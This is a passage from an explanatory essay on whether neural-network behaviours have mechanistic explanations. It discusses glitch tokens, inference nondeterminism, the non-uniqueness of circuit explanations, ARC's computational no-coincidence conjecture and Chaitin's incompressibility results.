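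Rumbelow and Watkins then prompted an instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the output was "distribute", and for "StreamerBot" it was "You're a jerk." In other cases the output was a claim not to have heard the question. They later tested the whole vocabulary on GPT-3, checked the failures with ChatGPT, and found 374 problem tokens. They described about 133 as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

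The decisive clue came from Reddit, whereas someone who took step (3) literally would have started by looking for a circuit that produces insults. Before training a model, developers choose its tokens by running a program called a tokenizer on a sample of text and giving common strings their own tokens. Readers discussing *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, recognised several of the strings as usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their names were common enough to get their own tokens. The readers suggested that developers then filtered out most of these comments before training. If so, the network had a token for " SolidGoldMagikarp" but almost no opportunity to learn what to do with it.

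In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo describe glitch tokens, which are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the training text. They found these tokens in a variety of models by examining the tokenizer and the weights and by prompting the models.

Unlike the trace, this explanation is short, covers many tokens in many models, and identifies what to change. The odd behaviour should disappear if developers either drop the tokens from the vocabulary or train on enough text that uses them. But the explanation is mostly about the tokenizer and the training data, so much of it fails the model-level condition.

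What happens inside the network is less clear. One commenter thought that the tokens cluster together because GPT-2 uses a single matrix both to read tokens and to predict them. But Rumbelow and Watkins also found these tokens near the average embedding in GPT-J, which uses two separate matrices.

The explanation also accounts for the general failure much better than for particular answers. We know why GPT-3 had no sensible response to " SolidGoldMagikarp", but not why it gave "distribute" rather than "umbrella". If training left the token's embedding nearly random, the answer depended on what the rest of the network happened to do with numbers it had never learned to use. There may be no explanation of that particular answer much shorter than the full record of the computation.

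### Different answers at temperature zero

Some of the strange responses also varied between attempts. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat " guiActiveUn", it responded "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. This was surprising because they had set the temperature to zero, a setting at which the program always picks the most probable token. They reported that the odd tokens "break determinism", but a commenter replied that the responses of OpenAI's models also varied with ordinary prompts, because the probability of a likely token could vary by about 1% between calls.

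The usual explanation began with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors divide their work among many cores. If the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the processor adds their results as they arrive, the total will vary unpredictably too.

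*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, accepts the point about rounding but rejects the point about cores. The company ran the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor a thousand times and got exactly the same result each time. It also points out that a language model can produce its output without any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

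According to Thinking Machines, the real cause is that the load from other users varies. A server saves time by processing many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can do whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one ranks first, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

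Thinking Machines proposed keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. The programmer Simon Willison reports in a blog post that the company's code does this and makes the language model Qwen3-8B run deterministically. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the variation stops when the supposed cause is removed.

Nobody could have found this cause by studying circuits, because the weights were the same on both occasions. A researcher could compare two traces to find where the numbers began to differ, but she would have to look at the server to learn why.

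A defender of step (3) could fairly object that the variation is not a behaviour of the network. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the server belongs to the system around the model, and they acknowledge that model-level explanations may be insufficient for understanding a system. But a person who gets two answers to the same question does not know in advance whether the network or the server caused the difference. The objection also does not apply to glitch tokens, because GPT-3's response to " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a behaviour of the network, and most of what we know about its cause concerns the tokenizer and the training data.

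### Many circuits for one behaviour

Step (3) refers to "the" explanation, as though each behaviour had only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour is unique. They also think it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted the activations at every layer and stood up to experiments that changed them, but did not roughly describe what the network is doing.

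In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

We can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. A mechanistic explanation should identify which procedure the network follows and which neurons carry out each step.

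Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies for answering such questions. In the one that starts from the network, they ran every possible circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

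The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that might implement it. To test a match, a researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks that the two still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

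Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation by the circuit method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping by the algorithm method.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only about which neurons implement it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so there are few chances to catch a wrong interpretation. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might rule out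 many more explanations.

Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, though those layers were again only three neurons wide.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into interpretable features, do not give a unique set of features. But they also cite studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed much the same across training and model sizes, while the components that implemented it changed. So there may sometimes be a single explanation at Marr's algorithmic level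 even when there are many at the level of neurons. We cannot count on this, though, since two different algorithms fitted the XOR network equally well.

When two theories in biology fit the evidence equally well, biologists can usually look for more evidence. For the XOR network, little evidence is left to find, because anyone can print the trace for each of the four inputs. Experiments that set the neurons to unusual values might distinguish between some of the candidate algorithms. If several still remain, they may all be accurate summaries of the same arithmetic, with no further fact about which is the network's "real" algorithm.

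For some purposes this does not matter. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues recognise that a pragmatist might ask only that an explanation help us predict or control a network. They mention a dispute over one method of finding variables inside networks. Critics objected that the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanation was still useful for prediction and control.

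For other purposes, finding one explanation may not be enough. An engineer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour may disable the circuit she has found, only to discover that another circuit still produces it. Hu and colleagues describe something similar in language models, where later components can partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. Assurance about untested inputs is even harder to get, because two explanations may agree on every input tried so far and disagree about the next. Choosing the simpler explanation does not solve this problem. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one candidate, and they doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

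Step (3) is therefore true of every behaviour only if we count the trace as the explanation. Determinism guarantees a trace, but not a mechanistic explanation short enough to use. GPT-3's "distribute" has a trace, as every output does, and a history that involves a tokenizer and a counting forum, but it may have no such explanation.

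## A narrower principle: surprising facts have reasons

Some researchers, mainly at the Alignment Research Center, rely on a principle from mathematics instead of the principle of sufficient reason. The mathematical principle applies to far fewer facts, but if it is true, the reasons for those facts would be more useful than an execution trace.

### Gowers and the digits of pi

Mathematicians believe many statements that nobody has proved. For example, most mathematicians think pi is a normal number, which means its digits and groups of digits appear as often as they would in a random sequence. In the long run, 3 would make up a tenth of the digits, 37 a hundredth of the pairs, and so on. But nobody has even proved that pi's digits aren't all 0s and 1s after some point.

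Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, defends his belief that pi is normal. If it were not, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits, and almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Since people have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without seeing any pattern, there is probably no bias.

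The first step relies on the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Gowers has no proof of this and appeals to his experience as a mathematician.

One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. Someone who had calculated only twelve places would see only nines and wrongly conclude that the number was an integer. The nines appear because the number is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the integers 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are extremely small.

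This example also shows how the principle differs from induction. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, imagines that 11% of the first million digits of pi had been 3s. Induction would lead us to expect the same excess of 3s in later digits, while the no-coincidence principle would lead us to expect a reason for the excess. We would need to know that reason to tell whether the pattern would continue.

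The reason need not be a proof. Every prime number except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The primes that leave 3 are usually slightly ahead (by 13 to 11 among the primes below 100, for example), although one might expect the two kinds to be equally common. Mathematicians can prove this pattern, called Chebyshev's bias, only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved. But they have an informal explanation. Theory predicts an even split for a count that includes the squares of primes, at a lower weight, as well as the primes themselves. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes that leave 1 have to be slightly scarcer to compensate.

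### Facts that may have no reason

The principle of sufficient reason demands a reason for every fact, whereas Gowers's principle covers only facts that would otherwise be outrageous coincidences. In an answer on the website Edge, Freeman Dyson gave an example of a fact that the first principle covers and the second doesn't. He claimed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that this is impossible to prove. For example, reversing 131072 gives 270131, which is not a power of five.

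A rough calculation shows why he might be right. For any given number of digits, there are three or four powers of two and one or two powers of five. If reversing the digits of a power of two is like picking a number at random, the chance of a match among 30-digit numbers is less than 1 in 10²⁹, and it falls tenfold with each further digit. Once somebody has checked the small cases, we should expect never to find a match. So Dyson's claim may be true for no deeper reason than that an unlikely event never happens. A believer in the principle of sufficient reason would have to insist on a deeper one, but Gowers would not, because nothing surprising has occurred.

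Gowers's principle, unlike Pruss's version of the principle of sufficient reason, can apply to the output of a fixed network on a fixed input if that output is surprising enough.

### A precise version for circuits

"Outrageous" and "reason" are both vague. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) proposes a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. This version is about circuits, which pass a string of bits through a series of simple gates to produce another string. A circuit is reversible if each gate always turns different inputs into different outputs, so that one can work backwards from the output to the input.

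Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The surprising property, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, the verifier, which receives the circuit C and a string of bits π, called the advice string (the letter has nothing to do with the number pi), and which meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has the property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
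- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

V must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates each. We choose each gate at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

The advice string serves as the explanation. It is a formal explanation, which means it describes structure in a form an algorithm can use and a human doesn't have to understand. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with the property P has some feature that a short advice string can identify and that most random circuits lack.

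To see why P is surprising, suppose a random circuit shuffles its possible inputs like a deck of cards. We can then calculate, in four steps, the chance that it has property P.

1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs.
2. The chance that the output for any one of them ends in n zeros is 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.
3. The outputs are nearly independent, so the chance that none of them ends in n zeros is about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) multiplied by itself 2²ⁿ times.
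4. For a large number N, (1 − 1/N)ᴺ is close to 1/e. With N = 2ⁿ, the product in step 3 is this quantity raised to the power 2ⁿ, which gives a chance of about e^(−2ⁿ).

When n = 5, the circuit takes 15 bits, and 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that also ends in five zeros, so we would expect about 32 to do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻³², or roughly 10⁻¹⁴.

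Some circuits do have the property. The simplest flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. Nobody would call this a coincidence, because the structure that produces it is obvious. The Center conjectures that every circuit with the property has some such structure, even when it is much harder to see.

A chance of 10⁻¹⁴ is not yet outrageous in the Center's sense, because there are vastly more than 10¹⁴ circuits of this size, and some will have P by luck. But as n grows, the chance shrinks much faster than the number of circuits increases. At n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to build a circuit of the kind described above, and each has a chance of about 10^−455,000 of having P. Hilton explains that the Center chose P because, for large n, we would not expect even one circuit to have it by chance.

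### Why 99% and not 100%

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions partly by whether somebody who knows the answer can prove it quickly to somebody who doesn't. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is such a question, because the solution is the proof. A question belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) gives the example of whether two circuits always produce the same output. A single input on which they differ proves that they don't, but there may be no short proof that they do.

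The question whether a circuit has the property P belongs to coNP. To show that it doesn't, we need only produce one input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. It is also among the hardest questions in coNP, because we can translate any other question in the class into it. The Center's proof starts from an ordinary circuit that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. It builds a reversible circuit with three blocks of n bits, which runs the original on the first block and flips the third block whenever the answer is 0. The new circuit has the property P exactly when the original never outputs 1. (The post has this condition the wrong way round, evidently by a slip.)

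Suppose that V had to reject every circuit without the property, not just 99% of random circuits. An advice string that V accepted would then be a short proof that a circuit had the property. Because P is one of the hardest questions in coNP, every question in coNP would then have short proofs for its "yes" answers, and NP and coNP would be the same. Most complexity theorists, and the Center, believe that they differ.

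The 99% condition makes V's task much easier. Almost all random circuits look random in every simple respect, just as almost all long random strings of bits are about half zeros. V can therefore accept any circuit with a suspicious feature that might lead to P, without proving that it does. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. The estimated chance that such a circuit has P is about 1/e, or 37%, instead of e^(−2ⁿ). V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and it can accept the rest too, because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

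The 99% figure is fairly arbitrary. One reader of the post argued that, given an extra assumption, it could be as close to 100% as we like, although the computation V needs would increase steeply. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible but does not see why the extra assumption should hold.

By October 2026 nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture, and neither is likely soon. The conjecture is true if NP and coNP are the same, so refuting it would prove that they differ, which is a famous unsolved problem. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the conjecture, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit has the property by luck. The Center still hopes to find a particular verifier that appears to work.

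The evidence so far is slight. In the LessWrong comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Center reports experiments in which small circuits with property P had a very obvious structure. Whether the same is true of large circuits is still open. Many theoretical computer scientists apparently think the conjecture is false.

### From circuits to neural networks

The Center studies reversible circuits to help it understand neural networks. A network's loss measures how bad its predictions are, and the Center finds it surprising that a trained network has a far lower loss on its training data than a network with random weights. By the no-coincidence principle, something about the network's internal structure should account for this. The Center wants a formal explanation of that structure that accounts for all of the low loss. It hopes that algorithms could use the explanation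 to detect when a network produces an output for an unusual reason, or to estimate the risk of very rare failures.

According to the preface to the LessWrong copy, belief in the Alignment Research Center's research agenda depends at least partly on belief in the conjecture. The Center says it might "lose faith in our belief that neural networks are explainable" (in its own sense of "explainable") and "pivot to a new research direction" if the conjecture turned out to be false.

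This is a better foundation than the principle of sufficient reason, because something could count against it. But the step from circuits to networks is an analogy, and the conjecture could be true without helping much. The Center admits that V might accept the right circuits without the advice string describing their structure in any natural sense. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. Polynomial length is also a loose limit. For a network with 1.5 billion weights, it would allow an explanation 1.5 billion times as long as the network, although the Center expects that one not much longer than the circuit would be enough. Even if an explanation exists, the conjecture leaves open whether anyone could find it.

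One commenter suggested removing the analogy by stating the conjecture directly for transformers. The surprising property would be a low average loss on text from some specified random process. But a verifier could ignore the advice string and estimate the average loss by running the network on a sample of the text, so this version looks likely to be true whether or not networks have explanations. The principle has more content for properties that sampling cannot establish, such as a network never producing a certain dangerous output on any of an astronomical number of inputs.

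### Versions that failed

The Center's first attempt had the same problem. That attempt concerned circuits that turn n bits into a single bit, and the surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could test a circuit on a few inputs and accept it if every output was 1. Any circuit that always outputs 1 would pass without an explanation.

A second problem was that a sufficiently deep random circuit of the ordinary kind usually computes a constant function, giving the same output for every input. Always outputting 1 would be extremely unlikely if a coin toss decided each output, but it is normal for these circuits.

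The next version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. The sampling trick fails here because only about one output in 2ⁿ would be all zeros by chance, so a small sample would probably contain none even if the circuit did produce them. But these were still ordinary random circuits, which tend to compute constants, so the Center moved to reversible circuits, which scramble their inputs.

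Before trying circuits, the Center had considered counting triangles. Hilton describes a random network of connections among three groups of n points. Each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability about 1/√n, and a triangle is three points, one from each group, that are all connected to each other. With 10,000 points in each group and a probability of 1%, there will be about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. If we found well over ten million, the count would be thousands of standard deviations above the average, and we would want to know why.

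In this case the no-coincidence principle is provably true. Given a short advice string, a verifier can recognise the outrageous cases in time proportional to the number of connections, which is too little time to count the triangles one by one. Others extended the result to polygons with more sides. But Hilton finds the result relatively uninteresting, because triangles offer too little room for different kinds of structure.

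Such easy successes tell us little about neural networks. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the principle to fail in general but to hold for many "squishy" systems (roughly, those we can compress), though for "dumb reasons". The triangles fit the second expectation. Nobody has shown whether the principle fails for large reversible circuits, or whether trained networks are more like the triangles or the circuits.

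### Surprising compared with what?

The problem of circuits that compute constants is an example of a more general problem. A fact is surprising only relative to some expectation about what would happen by chance, and in mathematics nothing happens by chance, so we have to choose a baseline.

Gowers illustrates this with a prime number. He takes five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, adds them to 1,000,000 and gets 1,006,441. Before checking, he gives this number a 7% chance of being prime, because about 7% of the numbers in that range are. It is prime. Although the number isn't random, Gowers treats his way of choosing it as one of many similar ways, most of which would have given a number that isn't prime. If he had used the last five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰ instead, the result would have been even, so 7% would have been the wrong figure.

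For neural networks, the obvious baseline is a network with random weights. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when such a network behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They prove that for very wide networks the answer depends on the activation function, the non-linear operation that each neuron applies. They assume that the random weights are scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers.

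Suppose two inputs produce signals with correlation k at one layer. At the next layer the correlation is g(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …, where the coefficients are non-negative, add up to 1 and depend only on the activation function. Over many layers, the correlation converges to a fixed value, unless the original inputs were multiples of each other. That value is zero exactly when c₀ is zero, because then g(0) = 0 and uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated. The coefficient c₀ is zero exactly when the activation function's average output is zero for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

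The function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1 and treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, meets this condition. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails it, with a c₀ of 1/π, or about 0.32. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one such step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and in a deep network the correlation approaches 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output brings the average to zero and makes the outputs nearly independent again.

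What counts as a coincidence depends heavily on how correlated a network's outputs are across inputs. Imagine that one output of a random network is positive for each of a thousand unrelated inputs. If its values on those inputs are independent, the chance of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and we should look for a reason, but if they are almost perfectly correlated, the chance is close to one half.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Here the property P is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n values are all negative. As stated, however, this property does not seem to be rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving all negative values, so the chance that none does is about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2ⁿ, or roughly 1/e. If the outputs behave as the proposal intends, more than a third of random networks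 have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of these while accepting at most 1% of random networks, which is impossible. This is easy to repair by requiring only that the first third of the output values are never all negative, which makes the estimate tiny again. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their version is true.

Random weights may also be the wrong baseline for many of the questions people ask about trained networks. GPT-2's ability to produce grammatical English is very surprising compared with a random network, but not compared with other trained language models. Among those, a model that lied to its users more than the others did would stand out. The baseline therefore affects which behaviours need explaining, and the no-coincidence principle does not determine which one to use. Hilton concedes that the choice of baseline in the Center's worked examples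 is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unresolved.

### Doubts within mathematics

Several readers of the Center's post thought that the principle fails even in pure mathematics. One pointed out that some numerical patterns hold for an extremely long time before breaking, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. This reader argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if every striking pattern had a manageable explanation. The Center answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof, as with Chebyshev's bias. The reader replied that any precise system of heuristic arguments will have gaps of its own. He also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what many simple programs do is to run them. If a program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation except that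 this is what happened when we ran it.

Gowers would avoid such cases by restricting his principle to sufficiently natural statements, and devotes much of his paper to what makes a statement natural. Hilton prefers to measure how complicated the statement is. A 10-bit description can pick out one of about a thousand statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and none of the ten needs a reason. A fact needs a reason only if it is much less probable than the length of its description would lead us to expect. The program that stops after 100 steps needs no reason, because there are so many programs and numbers of steps to choose from.

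This answers the objection about arbitrary programs, but it does not show that every fact that passes Hilton's test has a reason. The suggestion that a precise system of heuristics must have blind spots is still serious, though nobody has produced an outrageous coincidence of this kind and shown that it has no reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center until January 2025 and left doubtful that its agenda was viable. In one post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi objects to the hope of finding an adequate explanation for every phenomenon in a network, because some "simply don't have any real explanation". The clearest cases are facts a network has copied from its training data, such as "Obama" following "Barack". But he suspects the difficulty also arises for networks that carry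 out simple algorithmic tasks, where everything is a matter of mathematics.

At the time, the Center itself was prepared to make such exceptions. It expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as a queen in chess being worth about nine pawns, even though this follows from the rules. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that it had changed its mind, and that "in a purely computational system we explain everything". For example, researchers should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a number of games.

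The new position is bolder and easier to test, and it changes what an explanation has to contain. The 2026 reply accepts that a network has endless unimportant details without structure, and leaves those to extra computation instead of the explanation. The Center's later work therefore gives a central place to the matching sampling principle, which concerns whether an estimate deduced from a network's weights can be as accurate as one from running samples.

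### How this changes step (1)

If we replace the principle of sufficient reason with Gowers's principle, step (1) no longer covers every behaviour. Hilton's test shows roughly which behaviours it still covers. When GPT-3 responded to " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", some token had to come first, and a random choice among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens would have had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing that one. But specifying that token also takes a choice among 50,000, so nothing is left over to explain.

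Suppose that a network gives the right surname for each of a hundred politicians. Random guessing would achieve this about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts, and the pattern takes only a few words to describe. By Gowers's principle there must be a reason, though it may be just that the network has stored a list of the names.

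## What remains when all structure has been described

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. The procedure is public and a programmer can learn every step, but nobody can explain why a particular file's fingerprint begins with 1 rather than 0 except by running the procedure. The designers intended this, because a shortcut would help forgers. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center doubts that any explanation of a circuit computing such a function could do better than treating its output as random.

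Even a mechanism that people understand completely can apparently produce facts that have no explanation beyond the computation itself. GPT-3's output "distribute" may be one of them.

### Strings with no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line loop can print it. Chaitin's *Scientific American* article *The Limits of Reason* gives pi as another example, since a short program can calculate its digits. For a random number with a million digits, the shortest program is about as long as the number, because it has to contain the digits. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

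Most strings are like the random number, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Programs are also strings of bits, so at most 2ⁿ − 1 of them are shorter than n bits. Each program prints at most one string, so some strings have no program shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs are at least ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 by twenty or more. These bounds are the same whether the strings have a hundred bits or a billion.

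Chaitin, who helped to found algorithmic information theory, thinks that understanding something means compressing it. He compares a scientific theory to a program that computes the observations. A theory as long as the observations is worthless, he argues, because even random data have a theory of that length. He finds the same idea in Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that the concept of a law becomes empty if laws can be as complicated as we like. By this standard, most strings have no theory, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

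Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. A program consisting of GPT-2's weights and a loop over every possible input would print GPT-2's complete behaviour. The program would fill a few gigabytes, while the table it prints would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. GPT-2's behaviour is therefore extremely compressible in Kolmogorov's sense, and GPT-2 is the compressed version. But this does not help an interpretability researcher, who wants a description that is shorter than the network or quicker to use than running it on each input. The residual randomness in a behaviour is the part that has no such description.

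### Chaitin's number Ω

Chaitin's best-known claim is that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. His examples come from the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a given program will stop.

Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, until the computer needs no more bits. Chaitin defines Ω as the probability that this program eventually halts. The tosses produce any particular program of N bits with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so Ω is the sum of 2⁻ᴺ over all the programs that halt. In his toy example, only the programs 110, 11100 and 11110 halt, so Ω is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16, or 0.0011 in binary.

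In a real programming language, infinitely many programs halt, and someone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could find out which programs of up to N bits do. She would run all programs side by side, adding 2^(−L) to a total whenever a program of L bits halted, until the total matched those N digits. Any program of up to N bits that was still running would never halt, because its contribution would make the total too large. But no program much shorter than N bits can solve the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits, so none can compute the first N digits of Ω. Likewise, axioms that contain much less than N bits of information cannot be used to prove the values of N digits of Ω.

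*Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* (Chaitin, 2004) describes these digits as "true for no reason" and presents them as a challenge to the principle of sufficient reason. *Epistemology as Information Theory* describes them more carefully, as true for "no reason simpler than themselves".

In *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Koskensilta (2006) reports the logician Torkel Franzén's complaint that it is unclear what "true for a reason" means here. Koskensilta suggests that each digit does have a reason, namely that certain programs halt and others do not. Another message in the same discussion accuses Chaitin of confusing what one set of axioms can prove with what can be proved at all, since every digit is provable from some axioms.

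These critics are right about the unqualified version. The digits of Ω have a ground, so they are not brute facts. They probably would not have troubled Leibniz either, since he believed that some reasons can be found only after infinitely many steps. The careful version survives the criticism, because any explanation of N digits of Ω will contain about N bits. It is also the only version that could apply to neural networks, since we can compute a network's output given enough time, which we cannot do for Ω.

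### Why random bits are not coincidences

Gowers's no-coincidence principle can be true even if infinitely many mathematical facts have no simpler reason. The principle requires a reason only for outrageous coincidences, and a random bit is not a coincidence.

The essay *Randomness* illustrates the point with a conversation between Samuel Johnson and the poet James Beattie. Beattie thought it remarkable that he had seen both the first and the last of London's numbered hackney coaches, No. 1 and No. 1000. Johnson replied that he was just as likely to see those two as any other two. Johnson was right about the probability, but Beattie had noticed that very few pairs of numbers stand out in this way.

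Similarly, a hundred heads in a row are as probable as any other sequence of a hundred tosses. *Notes to Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a monkey that types *Hamlet*, which is no less likely than any other text of the same length. The philosopher David Lewis called such events "quasi-miracles". They are remarkable because of their pattern, which we can measure with Kolmogorov complexity. Fewer than 2²¹ sequences of a hundred tosses have a description of twenty bits or less, so the chance of getting one of them is below 1 in 6 × 10²³. If we did get one, we would be right to suspect the coin.

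An incompressible sequence of a hundred tosses also has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but it takes about a hundred bits to describe. Hilton's test compares a fact's improbability with the length of its description, so it leaves nothing to explain here. Chaitin's digits also look like coin tosses, so Gowers has nothing to explain about them. Neither case affects the Center's conjecture about reversible circuits, which concerns only a property that chance would almost never produce.

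### A circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs

A single behaviour can be partly structure and partly residual randomness. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple estimate from the circuit's gates is that it outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is about 49%.

Chance could not have produced this discrepancy, small as it looks. The circuit has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. If a coin toss had decided each output, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.5/√(2¹⁰⁰), which is less than a trillionth of a percentage point. A gap of one percentage point is more than 20 trillion standard deviations, so by the no-coincidence principle there must be a reason for it.

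One possible reason is that different gates use the same inputs. The Center gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 when two conditions hold: x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each condition holds on a quarter of inputs, so if we treat them as independent, we expect the circuit to output 1 on 1/16 of inputs. But x₂ appears in both conditions, so only three bits need to be 1, and the right answer is 1/8. An explanation that included all such overlaps might account for the missing point without running the circuit on any input.

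Alternatively, the circuit might depend only on its first 10 bits and ignore the other 90. There would then be 1,024 distinct cases. If their outputs are like coin tosses, we should expect 512 of them (50%) to be 1, with a standard deviation of 16 (about 1.6 percentage points). The observed 49% corresponds to about 502 cases, well within one standard deviation of 512. More than half of all random functions on ten bits would be at least that far from 512.

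The average's large distance from 50% needed an explanation, and the explanation is that only ten bits matter. Once this is taken into account, the gap of 20 trillion standard deviations disappears, although nobody has explained the figure of 49% itself. The exact count of 502 belongs to what the Center calls the circuit's "unexplainable randomness", and the only way to find it is to check the 1,024 cases.

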